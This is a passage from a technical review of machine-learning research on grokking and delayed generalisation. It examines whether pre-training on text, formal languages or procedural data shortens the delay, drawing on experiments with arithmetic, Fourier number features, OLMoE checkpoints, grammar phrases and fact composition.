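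To obtain text without arithmetic, Zeng and colleagues started from OpenWebText, a public collection of about eight million web documents, and dropped those they could not confidently identify as English. They wrote numbers below a million as words, so that "100%" became "one hundred percent". Finally, they removed every document that still contained characters not found in ordinary prose, such as + or =, which left 45% of the documents. A network trained on these was far worse at predicting arithmetic problems than one trained on the same amount of unfiltered text, which confirms that the filter removed most of the arithmetic.

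The filter kept number words, so the network could learn that "four" follows "three", and a sentence such as "two plus two is four" would pass. Zeng and colleagues also left dates and times in their common formats, so some digits probably remained.

The networks then trained on 10,000 addition and subtraction problems with two to four single-digit numbers, such as 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. None had a zero on the left-hand side or zero as its answer, so the symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. Every test problem had a zero on the left-hand side or zero as its answer.

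Zeng and colleagues compared four networks. Three were the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 124 million parameters. One of these was pre-trained on the filtered text, one on unfiltered text, and one not at all. The fourth had 800,000 parameters and no pre-training. Over 50,000 steps, accuracy on new problems without zero rose and levelled off, but none of the four learned to solve problems containing zero. Two open models with a billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, also failed. Their pre-training data already included arithmetic, so Zeng and colleagues replaced the digits and operators with new symbols.

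In a second experiment, between 1 and 1,024 of the 10,000 training problems contained zero. The network pre-trained on filtered text solved more than 60% of the test problems when trained with 64 zero problems, and more than 90% with 1,024. A network of the same size without pre-training consistently needed more zero problems to match it. Zeng and colleagues estimated that pre-training reduced the number needed by 48.5% on average (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 55.9%, five seeds), so 64 zero problems with pre-training would be equivalent to about 124 without it.

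The two networks also differed in vocabulary. The pre-trained network kept GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens (words, parts of words and symbols), while the untrained one had only the 15 symbols that the problems require. The larger vocabulary gives the pre-trained network many more wrong outputs to rule out, so it probably puts that network at a disadvantage and does not explain its better results.

The 48.5% is a saving in data. Zeng and colleagues averaged test accuracy over the last 1,000 of 25,000 steps, so their results show each network's final performance but not when it improved. In the first experiment, accuracy on problems involving zero stayed low while training accuracy was high, but this does not show a memorisation phase. In grokking, the training examples are enough to determine the rule. Here the training problems contained almost nothing about how to add or subtract zero, so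 there was little reason to expect longer training to help. Looking for a delay would require comparing accuracy on the problems involving zero used for training with accuracy on new ones throughout the second experiment.

In the first experiment, the pre-trained networks also had a lower training loss throughout than those without pre-training, so pre-training helped with fitting as well.

To test whether zero is special, Zeng and colleagues also left out each of the other digits in turn. The networks performed best when the missing digit was in the middle of the range and worst when it was 0 or 9, though 1 was also hard. In base 8, the hardest digits were 0 and 7. A network seems to infer the meaning of an unfamiliar digit from similar ones. In one run without the digit 5, about 80% of the wrong answers to problems containing a 5 matched the answers the network would have given with a 6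 in its place. In the run without 0, the network most often treated 0 as a 4 or a 5. Zero is therefore hard at least partly because it is at the end of the range.

Pre-training reduced the arithmetic training by at most a few hundred problems. It took about 48 billion tokens of text, more than 2,000 times as many as the arithmetic training.

The experiment also does not show which structure the network reused. It might be the idea of "nothing", the order of the number words, or something more general, such as a tendency to attend to nearby symbols. Zeng and colleagues did not compare their network with one pre-trained on shuffled text, which would help to tell these possibilities apart.

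### What ordinary text teaches about numbers

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that pre-training on ordinary text, which contains digits as well as number words, leaves Fourier features in a network. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260, using 80% of the pairs for training. The network reached 99.7% accuracy on held-out questions, compared with 94.4% for the same architecture trained from random weights.

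The fine-tuned network combined approximate and exact information. When it added 15 and 93, some layers favoured numbers near 108, while others favoured even numbers or numbers ending in 8, and only 108 fits all of these. The approximate part came mostly from the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, and the exact part mostly from the attention layers. Zhou and colleagues checked this by removing waves of different periods from each kind of layer. Removing the long waves from the feed-forward layers cut accuracy to 36%, and the answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still right. Removing the short waves from the attention layers cut accuracy to 78%, and the errors were smaller than 6.

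The short waves had periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and the pre-trained model's number embedding had the same periods. These waves are Fourier features like those in grokked networks, but their periods all divide evenly into 10, the base of the decimal system. The network trained from scratch had no such features, and its answers were often off by one.

Zhou and colleagues then transferred only the embedding. GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, reached 54% accuracy when trained from scratch. With a frozen pre-trained embedding and all other weights randomly initialised, it reached 100% on all five seeds and learned much faster. Freezing the embedding may have contributed to the gain.

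In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a comparison that avoids this problem, and traced the features to the text itself. Even a count of how often each number appears in a large collection of text shows periods of 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people write round numbers more often. All the language models they examined had these periods in their number embeddings.

A linear classifier can read a number's last digit from its embedding only if the embedding has a periodic component, but having one is not enough. Suppose an embedding places each number *n* from 0 to 999 at the point *n* on a line. The numbers ending in 0 have an average position of 495, those ending in 1 an average of 496, and so on up to 504. Fu and colleagues prove that the embedding has a component with period 10 (or a fraction of it, such as 5) exactly when these averages differ, as they do here.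 But the ten groups are interleaved along the line, so a linear classifier can hardly work out the last digit from the position. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger component with period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, yet a linear classifier could not read the last digit from the LSTM's embedding at all.

Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters on altered versions of the same 10 billion tokens to find out which properties of text make the last digit readable. On their scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

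| Training text | Score for reading the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| Cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Only one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Cut into pieces of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged with those of another sequence | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw | about 0 |

The random draws preserved each number's overall frequency, so the embedding kept its periodic pattern but lost its readable structure. To learn that structure, the network must be trained on numbers alongside the words and other numbers that normally accompany them.

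Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned two of these networks to add numbers of six and nine digits. The network trained on unaltered text learned markedly faster than the one trained on text with randomly drawn numbers. The two texts differed only in their numbers, so general knowledge of language cannot explain the gap. For ordinary addition, this is good evidence that pre-training leaves structure that fine-tuning can use. The experiment measured the speed of learning but did not compare the time taken to fit the training examples with the time taken to generalise.

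### Why text embeddings leave the delay on modular addition

The delay remained, however, when Xu and colleagues used a ready-made text embedding for addition modulo 113, probably because the features from text have the wrong periods. In the networks of Fu and colleagues, a linear classifier could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, with scores of 96, 64 and 85. The score was 35 for 4 and near chance for 3, 7 and 9, which, like 113, share no factor with 10.

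The Fourier features that networks learn for addition modulo 113 complete a whole number of turns in 113 steps. A feature with period 10 completes 11.3 turns, so it ends 0.3 of a turn from where it began.

Features with period 10 can still give the last digit of the ordinary sum. For 60 + 70, that digit is 0, but the answer modulo 113 is 17. For about half the pairs in the table, the network would also have to detect that the sum has reached 113 and subtract 113, a step the embedding does not supply.

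Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 with its ordinary decimal addition, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could instead rotate August by six places.

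Feucht and colleagues established this by copying the model's internal values from one question to another. When they copied the values for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the values for six months after August into an addition problem, it answered 14. The same 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward neurons, performed the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

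The model often failed to convert a correct sum into the correct answer. For shifts of at most twelve months, it answered 82% of the month questions correctly, and most of its errors were on questions where the answer fell after the end of the year. On questions such as which month is twenty months after October, it could compute the correct sum, 30, and still give the wrong month. Copying the values from wrongly answered questions into an addition problem produced the correct sum 63% of the time. The model was also poor at explicit addition modulo 7, 12 and 24. Pre-training had given it a reusable way to add, but it was unreliable at the conversion that modular addition also requires.

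This explanation of Xu and colleagues' result is an inference, because they used a model that embeds whole texts, while Fu and colleagues studied the number embeddings inside language models. The two kinds of embedding may differ, although *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that number embeddings are wave-like and very similar across different language models. If the explanation is right, text embeddings should help more with addition modulo 100 than modulo 113, because features of period 5 and 10 complete a whole number of cycles in 100 but not in 113.

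Fu and colleagues found some evidence that the periods depend on where numbers wrap around. When they trained networks from scratch on addition in base 15, the embeddings revealed remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, which cannot be split into smaller factors that share no divisor greater than 1, the periods were arbitrary and the remainders could not be read from the embeddings.

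*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) tests more directly whether the structure has to match the task. The experiment added a second objective to the training of a one-layer transformer on modular addition. This objective pulled together the network's internal representations of pairs in the same group, and the groups came from one of three rules:

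- Pairs with the same sum, (*a* + *b*) mod *p*, which is the structure of the task itself.
- Pairs with the same difference, (*a* − *b*) mod *p*, which is just as regular but belongs to another task.
- Random groups of the same sizes.

Only the groups with the same sum led to earlier generalisation, and only 22 of the 30 runs with these groups generalised. The groups with the same difference did not affect grokking, and the random groups prevented it. One possible reason is that a network can represent differences with the same Fourier features as sums, but can represent random groups only by memorising them.

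The result for differences differs from that of Furuta and colleagues, who found that an embedding trained on subtraction sped up addition. Their embedding was finished before addition training began, whereas here the network had to learn differences and sums at the same time. Useful features may need to be in place early to shorten the delay.

The same paper also gives a simpler alternative, in line with the results of Truong and colleagues. Holding the weight norm low, with no added structure, made networks grok 8.6 times faster at the median.

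### Bracket languages before natural language

Some researchers pre-train networks on data with no words or facts in it, so that the network can reuse only abstract structure. *LIME* (2021), an early example, used synthetic tasks for three basic kinds of reasoning (deduction, induction and abduction). Each task involved a rule with variables, a list of values for the variables, and the string that results from substituting them. The network received two of the three and had to produce the third. This pre-training was meant to prepare networks for mathematical benchmarks that had little training data.

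Later work used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on one of four such languages before training them on English web text. They expected a language to help if it had hierarchical dependencies, as sentences do, and if transformers could learn it in a way that also works on longer strings. For the second condition, they used C-RASP, a restricted programming language whose programs transformers can provably carry out.

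| Formal language | Example | Hierarchical | Expressible in C-RASP | Effect on learning English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type of bracket | ((())) | yes | yes | helped |
| Many types, nested | ([{}]) | yes | no | helped more |
| Many types, allowed to cross | ([{])} | yes | yes | helped most |
| A string and its copy | 123123 | no | no | harmed |

The best and worst languages fit the hypothesis, but the middle two do not fit well. A single type of bracket meets both conditions but helped less than many nested types, which meet only one. Having more types may matter in itself, because the network then has to track which types of bracket are open as well as how many.

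For the main comparison, Hu and colleagues trained networks with 160 million parameters on 665 million tokens of English. About 30 million tokens of crossing brackets gave the best result, and more than that made the network worse at English. All the useful languages showed this pattern of gains followed by losses.

Several controls show that not just any earlier training helps. Networks trained first on random strings learned English less well. Those trained first on copying also did worse on the usual measure of how well a network predicts text, but they were better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Using extra English instead of the brackets helped less. Hu and colleagues also generated imitations that had the same frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples as the real data but ignored the rule for matching brackets. Imitations based on longer sequences worked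 better, but none worked as well as the real language.

Hu and colleagues found direct evidence that the network kept using what it had learned from brackets when it moved on to English. After the bracket training, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets. They then trained the full network on English and switched off the other half. The network performed much better than when they switched off a random half, and better than when they kept only the heads that mattered least for brackets. The complete network did better still, so the bracket heads were not sufficient by themselves.

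A network with a billion parameters needed 1.63 billion tokens to reach a given loss when trained on English alone, but only 1.10 billion, or 33% fewer, when trained on brackets first. The lower total includes the 30 million bracket tokens, each of which replaced about 17 tokens of English. It excludes the compute used to find a suitable language and the right amount of it. Hu and colleagues note that this search takes a lot of compute, because each attempt requires training a language model.

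The saving applies to both stages of training combined, which is a stronger result than a faster second stage alone. However, it does not concern the memorisation phase, because English text was plentiful and the networks did not have to repeat examples.

### Data from simple procedures

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to data from other simple procedures. These included sorting a list, removing repeated symbols, merging two lists, tracking a stack of items, and applying Rule 110, which updates each cell in a row of zeros and ones according to its neighbours. They trained small two-layer transformers on one procedure and then on a separate task, with ten seeds for each combination.

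The benefit depended on which procedural data was paired with which task. On a recall task, where the network reads 30 labelled items and must return the one with a given label, pre-training on nested brackets raised accuracy from about 10% to 98%. Rule 110 helped most with addition when the digits came in reverse order, which let the network carry from one digit to the next as it wrote. The benefit disappeared when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each procedural sequence, which shows that it came from the symbols' order, not their frequencies.

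They also varied which layers they kept. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the remaining layers reset to random weights.

| Earlier training and layers kept | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Removing repeats, all layers | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Removing repeats, attention only | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
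| Rule 110, all layers | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Rule 110, feed-forward only | 8.7 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 77.1 |
| Attention from removing repeats, feed-forward from Rule 110 | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

These results suggest that fine-tuning does not always find the useful structure a network contains. After training on removing repeats, the network reached only 19% accuracy on recall when it kept both the attention and feed-forward layers from that training, but 89% when Jiang and colleagues kept only the attention layers. The same training also reduced accuracy on reversed addition from 76% to 45%.

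*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) argues that procedural training leaves separate useful structures in different parts of a transformer. It also cites a finding that pre-training helps little on tasks that do not involve generating text, which is a further reason to doubt that every new task will need what a network learned in pre-training.

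A change in weight size does not explain the gains from procedural training. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement, accuracy dropped sharply. Adding random noise to the weights also lowered accuracy quickly. The gains do not seem to come simply from procedural training making attention more selective either, because training networks to have more selective attention did not reproduce them.

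For language, code and mathematics, they compared how much ordinary data a network needed to reach the same loss with and without procedural training:

| Ordinary data | Tokens without procedural training | Share needed with it | Procedural tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 655 million | 55% | 2.1 million |
| Code with comments | 1 billion | 67% | 2.1 million |
| Mathematics problems in words | 1.6 billion | 86% | 10.4 million |

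The procedural data add less than 1% to the total, so almost all of the reduction is a net saving in computation. More procedural data did not always help. On web text, keeping only the feed-forward layers further reduced the share needed, to 42%. For code without comments, the attention layers were more useful, while data that mixed words with code or formulas benefited most from keeping both. The advantage persisted in networks with up to 1.3 billion parameters and on up to 10.5 billion tokens, which is still small compared with current language models.

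In these larger experiments, Jiang and colleagues gave the network a new random embedding after the procedural stage, because the procedural symbols do not correspond to words. All of the benefit therefore came from the inner layers. In Jia's experiments on modular arithmetic, however, transferring a donor's inner layers did not help unless the embedding or the output layer was transferred too. The difference may lie in what the layers had learned. Comparing or copying works in much the same way for any symbols, while the inner layers of an addition network depend on a particular arrangement of the numbers.

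### The missing comparison on a task that shows grokking

No published experiment appears to have trained the same network with and without language pre-training on a task that shows grokking, and compared the delays before generalisation. Xu and colleagues came closest with their text embedding, but the rest of their network started from random weights. In 2024, Furuta and colleagues described their grokking tasks as far removed from language models and left the connection to future work.

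Two studies of ordinary addition allow an indirect comparison. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to add numbers whose sum was at most 999, with a single token for each number. They trained on about 500,000 pairs for roughly 1,000 epochs. With the AdamW optimiser, one of two seeds grokked and the other never generalised. On a smaller version of the task, with numbers up to 260, Zhou and colleagues reached perfect accuracy on all five seeds by starting from a pre-trained embedding.

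Pre-training may therefore remove the delay for addition that suits the decimal system, but these two experiments cannot establish this because they differ in network size, number range and problem wording. Fu and colleagues also explain why results on single-token addition vary so much between seeds. No sum wraps around, so the problems do not force the network to learn any particular period. When a number spans several tokens of three digits each, every token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000. In that setting, networks trained from scratch learned features with periods of 2, 5 and 10 under both optimisers tried.

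A direct test could combine parts of these experiments. Pre-training on filtered text like that of Zeng and colleagues would ensure that the network had not already practised the task, and giving the pre-trained and untrained networks the same vocabulary would remove the difference that remained in their comparison. The training set would have to be small enough for the untrained network to grok. A third network, with its pre-trained weights shuffled within each layer as in Jiang and colleagues' control, would show whether any change in the delay came from learned structure or only from the size of the weights.

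## Delayed generalisation observed in language models during pre-training and fine-tuning

Grokking experiments repeat a small training set hundreds or thousands of times. Developers of large language models usually train on each piece of text about once, so these models may not have a memorisation phase. Training loss and held-out loss stay close as long as the text is new, as with the fresh examples in the curriculum theorems.

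A delay could still occur in narrower cases. A model might handle phrases that recur in a large corpus before it handles similar phrases it has never seen. It might also predict text about mathematics well long before it can solve mathematical problems. Fine-tuning could produce a delay too, because its datasets are often small enough for a model to go through them several times.

### Mathematical text and mathematical problems

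In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) looked for a lag between learning to predict text and learning to solve problems. They studied OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released its training data and intermediate checkpoints. They used ten checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000, and 10,000 training texts each from mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry.

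In the study, a text counts as memorised from the first checkpoint at which its loss is below a threshold and stays within 0.05 of its final value. The threshold differs between areas and is set so that 20 to 25% of the texts qualify before the last checkpoint. A test question counts as learned from the checkpoint after which the model answers it correctly almost every time.

The raw checkpoints follow instructions poorly, so Li and colleagues lightly fine-tuned each one before testing it. They also removed the 10% of test questions most likely to have appeared in the training data. They then grouped texts by when the model memorised them and questions by when it learned them, and paired the groups whose wording was most similar. They report four pairs for mathematics:

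| Texts memorised by step | Matched questions learned by step | Lag in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

Li and colleagues conclude that grokking occurs in pre-training, but at different times for different material, and that material memorised later takes longer to generalise. The checkpoints are about 120,000 steps apart, so these lags are approximate. The true lag in the first row could be between almost zero and about 125,000 steps.

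Li and colleagues also use "memorised" in an unusual sense. To check whether their loss threshold mattered, they varied it from 1.5 to 2.0, which means that the model gives each correct token an average probability of about 22% to 14%. A model at that level could not recite the text and may not even have seen it. Step 5,000 is less than 0.5% of the way through the run, so if the texts came in random order, the model had met almost none of the first group by then. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a text's loss can settle before the model trains on it, and that earlier work might have called this generalisation. The lags may therefore separate two kinds of generalisation, predicting unfamiliar text and solving problems.

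### Which experts handle each text

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Li and colleagues used the routing of tokens to look for changes inside the model after the loss had settled.

For each text, they ranked the experts in every layer by how heavily the router used them, and kept the top ones until these accounted for 70% of the total weight. The text's pathway is the layer-by-layer list of these experts. The distance between two pathways is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

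After the model had memorised a group of texts, the pathways within that group became more alike. The change was largest in the early layers, while in the last layer the pathways grew further apart. The distance between mathematics and code pathways showed no steady trend, so the router was not simply treating all text more uniformly. The experts chosen for a single text also became more consistent between neighbouring layers.

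Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy across the four areas, at −0.93 to −0.98 for pathway distance and 0.92 to 0.99 for consistency. Training loss correlated less strongly, at −0.07 to 0.79. However, these figures are based on few checkpoints. An earlier version of the paper, *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025), fits its trend lines to five, and any two quantities that change steadily over five checkpoints will correlate strongly.

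Li and colleagues also found correlations with the pathway measures in a 55-million-parameter model that they trained themselves and tested without fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning of OLMoE is unlikely to have produced the correlations. They did not repeat the paired measurement of lags on the smaller model.

### Why a lag does not identify its cause

In the modular addition experiments, the training set never changes, so if held-out accuracy rises late, the network must have found a better way to handle examples it already had. OLMoE, by contrast, trained on 485,000 more batches of mostly new text between steps 370,000 and 855,000. Any of that text could have taught it to solve the matched problems, and the earlier texts might have contributed nothing.

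Difficulty could also produce the pattern in the table. Advanced mathematical text is harder to predict than simple text, and advanced problems are harder to solve than simple ones, so a model would reach both late even if it learned them gradually and independently of each other. The criterion for questions is also stricter, because a text qualifies when the model predicts its tokens moderately well, while a question qualifies only when the whole answer is right at nearly every later checkpoint.

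The sudden jump in each group's accuracy is partly a result of how the questions were grouped. If researchers group all the questions that a model starts answering reliably at step 615,000, the group's accuracy has to rise sharply at that step, even if accuracy on the whole benchmark climbs smoothly.

To find out whether the memorised texts matter, researchers could train two copies of a model, omit the texts matched to one set of problems from one copy's data, and see whether that copy learns those problems later. This would be expensive with 7 billion parameters but feasible with 55 million.

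### Grammatical phrases a model has and has not met

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model before testing it and had no held-out set that matched the training data. Muckatira and colleagues built such a set for grammar using BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

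From each pair, they extracted the shortest phrases that contain the contrast, here "this sketch" and "this sketches". They then trained models from random weights on web text for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens, and searched that text for the phrases. A pair counts as exposed if either of its phrases appears word for word. The lag is the number of steps between 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and 80% on unexposed ones. The main results come from a model with 60 million parameters and three random seeds:

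| Grammatical pattern | Example | Lag in steps, by seed |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, set 1 | this sketch / this sketches | 500, 200, 100 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | the same kind of agreement | 0, 0, 0 |
| Subject and verb, set 1 | Paula references / Paula reference | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 | students perform / student perform | 300, 900, not reached |
| Irregular past forms | mushroom went / mushroom gone | 500, 600, 500 |
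| "There" with certain predicates | there is soon to / there is willing to | 500, 400, 400 |

To check whether the lags arose by chance, Muckatira and colleagues divided each set of pairs at random 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same. Random groups rarely produced lags as long as the real ones, except in the set with no lag and in one seed of the first determiner set. Models with 35 million and 130 million parameters generally showed a lag too.

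Muckatira and colleagues chose these six sets from the 67 in BLiMP. They left out 46 because the models learned them too early or never reached 80% accuracy, and others because they could not extract a short phrase or found too few exposed pairs. They dropped four more because accuracy on the unexposed pairs stayed below 80%, which may have removed some of the longest lags. Their main analysis also excludes the set with no lag. The lags in the table are therefore not typical of grammar in general.

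The difference between the groups may also come from word frequency rather than exposure. Phrases that appear in 200 million tokens tend to consist of common words, which a model learns early whether or not they appeared in that exact combination. The random groups match the real ones in size but not in word frequency. The search also covered all 2,000 steps, so a phrase can count as exposed even if it first appeared after the exposed group had reached 80%. Removing randomly chosen phrases from the training text would give two groups with equally common words that differ only in exposure.

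Muckatira and colleagues measured how many bits the model would need to encode each grammatical phrase, which is lower when the model assigns the phrase a higher probability. Most of the drop in bits came between step 100 and the point at which accuracy on the unexposed pairs reached 80%. This may partly reflect general improvement in the model, because about three quarters of the fall in overall training loss between steps 100 and 2,000 had happened by step 600.

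The changes in attention are more specific to grammar. In the example above, one attention head at "sketch" shifted from attending mostly to "Raymond" to attending mostly to "this", the word that determines whether the noun should be singular. For each pattern, the largest increases were in a few heads, which differed between patterns. Muckatira and colleagues also subtracted the model's internal values for the ungrammatical sentence from those for the grammatical one. The average difference over exposed pairs became better at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in most of the unexposed sets, but stayed near chance for the second subject–verb set.

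### Combining two facts

Questions that require two facts give a clearer test, because researchers can control which combinations a network has seen. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. An equivalent task with real facts would be to learn that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, then work out when Barack's wife was born. The network had to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

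Wang and colleagues trained a network from random weights on 40,000 single facts and on two-step questions built from 95% of them. With 7.2 two-step questions for every fact in that 95%, the network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on new combinations of facts was at most 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. This is a clear case of grokking on a task closer to language than modular arithmetic is, but the study did not compare the network with a pre-trained one.

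The ratio of two-step questions to facts controlled the delay. At a ratio of 18, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data, which took less than 25,000 steps. A higher ratio shortens the delay because it increases the storage needed for memorising but not for using the rule. At a ratio of 7.2, memorising everything means storing 38,000 facts and about 274,000 answers, or 312,000 items. At a ratio of 18, it means storing 722,000 items. A network that uses the rule stores each fact at most twice, or 76,000 items, at either ratio.

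When Wang and colleagues enlarged the dataset but kept the ratio fixed, the delay measured in epochs hardly changed. They argue that the distribution of the data matters, rather than a critical data size. This fits Varma and colleagues' efficiency argument, since adding facts here makes both the rule and memorisation less efficient.

The rule needs two copies because the network looks up the two facts in different layers. The lower layers find Michelle, and the upper layers find her date of birth. During the memorisation phase, the lower layers could already identify the intermediate person, and the upper layers slowly learned to use that information. But training does not push the upper layers to store a fact unless it serves as the second step in a training question. The network never succeeded on questions built from the remaining 5% of facts, even after 2 million steps. It succeeded with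 such facts when comparing two people's ages, for example, because it could look up both facts in the same layers.

### Added facts for real questions

In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) applied the finding about ratios to questions based on Wikipedia. The original dataset had only about one two-step question for every two facts. They used language models to generate more questions and facts, which raised the ratio to 8 questions per fact for comparisons, such as whether two places are in the same country, and to 6.25 for chains of facts.

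| Accuracy on facts never used in training questions | Original data | Added data |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59% | 96% |
| Chains of facts | 3% | 7% |

On comparisons, the network trained on the original data stopped improving once it had fitted its examples, while the one trained with added data kept improving. The comparison questions shown have yes-or-no answers, so an accuracy of 59% is not far above guessing. Chains of facts failed in the same way as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, although accuracy on new combinations of familiar facts reached 93%. These figures are from the best of three runs.

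Abramov and colleagues also trained their network only from random weights. They tested o1-mini, a pre-trained OpenAI model, which got 88% of the comparisons right. But o1-mini was not trained on this dataset, so its score cannot show how pre-training would affect the delay. They suggest for future work that pre-training and curricula could shorten the "memorization phase", but their experiments support only the benefit of adding data.

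### Teaching new facts to a network that has grokked

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what a network keeps after grokking in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*. They used a transformer that reuses the same weights in several layers, so facts stored for the first reasoning step are also available for the second. The network learned to chain facts that had appeared in training only on their own. It fitted its training data after about 100,000 training steps, identified the intermediate entity reliably after another 200,000, and gave stable final answers only after more than a million.

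They then trained another copy with extra two-step questions that put each of those facts in both positions. It reached the same internal method within 300,000 steps, which saved about 70% of the training. But the extra questions make the test easier, because the network no longer has to chain facts that appeared only on their own in training.

He and colleagues next fine-tuned both networks on 2,000 new facts, mixed with old facts and old two-step questions. Both could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a chain, but neither could use one as the second step without much more training or data. The longer training therefore gave no advantage over the faster training with more data.

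A third network had received extra questions in which the facts appeared only in the second position. Its accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but it did not reach its answers through the intermediate entity. After fine-tuning, it memorised the new facts but could not combine them. A late rise in accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a network has learned a method that carries over to new material.

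All the networks in this comparison had already trained on two-step questions. The immediate success with new first steps suggests that this earlier training removed a delay, but He and colleagues did not report the same fine-tuning on an untrained network, so their results do not show how long the delay would have been.

### Recalling facts about individuals

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) trained a small transformer on invented biographies. Each person had a name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer, and appeared in many biographies with different wording. The tests used sentence forms that the network had not seen for a given person, so it could score well only by knowing the facts, not by remembering sentences.

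The network quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was. Its performance then plateaued at the level of a model with no information about any individual, before it began to link people with their attributes. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

Unlike a memorisation phase, which comes after the network has fitted the facts, the plateau comes before. The plateau is still relevant to pre-training because Zucchet and colleagues identified what the network was building during this period and transferred it to a new network. To predict a birthplace, the network has to attend to the person's name. Until it does, the error signal from a wrong birthplace is spread over irrelevant words, and the layers that store facts learn slowly.

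They tested this by training a new network while replacing its attention patterns with those a reference network had at a chosen point in its own training. The new network had no plateau when the patterns came from after the reference network's plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than untrained ones, probably because the reference network was then attending to the type of attribute instead of the name. Both conditions used new networks learning the same task, so this experiment, unlike the observations of OLMoE, shows that the inherited attention patterns caused the faster learning. The total amount of training did not fall, since the reference network had to get through the plateau first.

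Uneven data also shortened the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues made the probability of drawing the person ranked *r* proportional to 1/*r*^α, where α = 0 makes everyone equally common. Values of α between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the shortest plateau. At 0.7, the most common person appears about 126 times as often as the person ranked 1,000th. Seeing a few people often helps the network learn to attend to names, which it can then do for everyone else. However, the network learns about rare people more slowly after the plateau, and it starts to overfit if the distribution is very uneven.

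A schedule that changes the data distribution during training can avoid this trade-off. In one experiment, the network trained on a subset of the people for a fixed number of steps and then on everyone equally. By the end, it had learned more than networks trained for the same number of steps on any fixed distribution. The gain was largest when there were many people and the network had only begun to learn about them. This curriculum relies on repetition rather than difficulty, because the early biographies are repeated more often but are no simpler than the later ones.

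### Why fine-tuning on new people goes badly

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the same network on new people, it lost much of its stored information about the old ones within a few hundred steps and learned very little about the new ones, even though it could already look up facts by name. Fine-tuning on more new people made this forgetting worse. With longer fine-tuning, the network did start to learn the new facts.

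One reason is that as soon as the network learned facts about the people in its training data, it also began to make overconfident, wrong predictions about people outside that data. Fine-tuning first has to correct these predictions, which damages the stored facts. The attention patterns changed little, so the damage was mostly in the feed-forward layers. A much simpler network with no attention showed the same behaviour. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the network recover some of its knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop.

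The attention patterns from pre-training therefore remained useful, while the stored facts interfered with learning new ones. In another experiment that changed the set of people at regular intervals, new people became easier to learn as training went on, so the benefit can outweigh the interference over a longer run. However, these facts are arbitrary. Knowing where one person was born does not help predict where another was born, so unlike in modular addition, there is no general rule for fine-tuning to find sooner.

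### From checkpoints to causes

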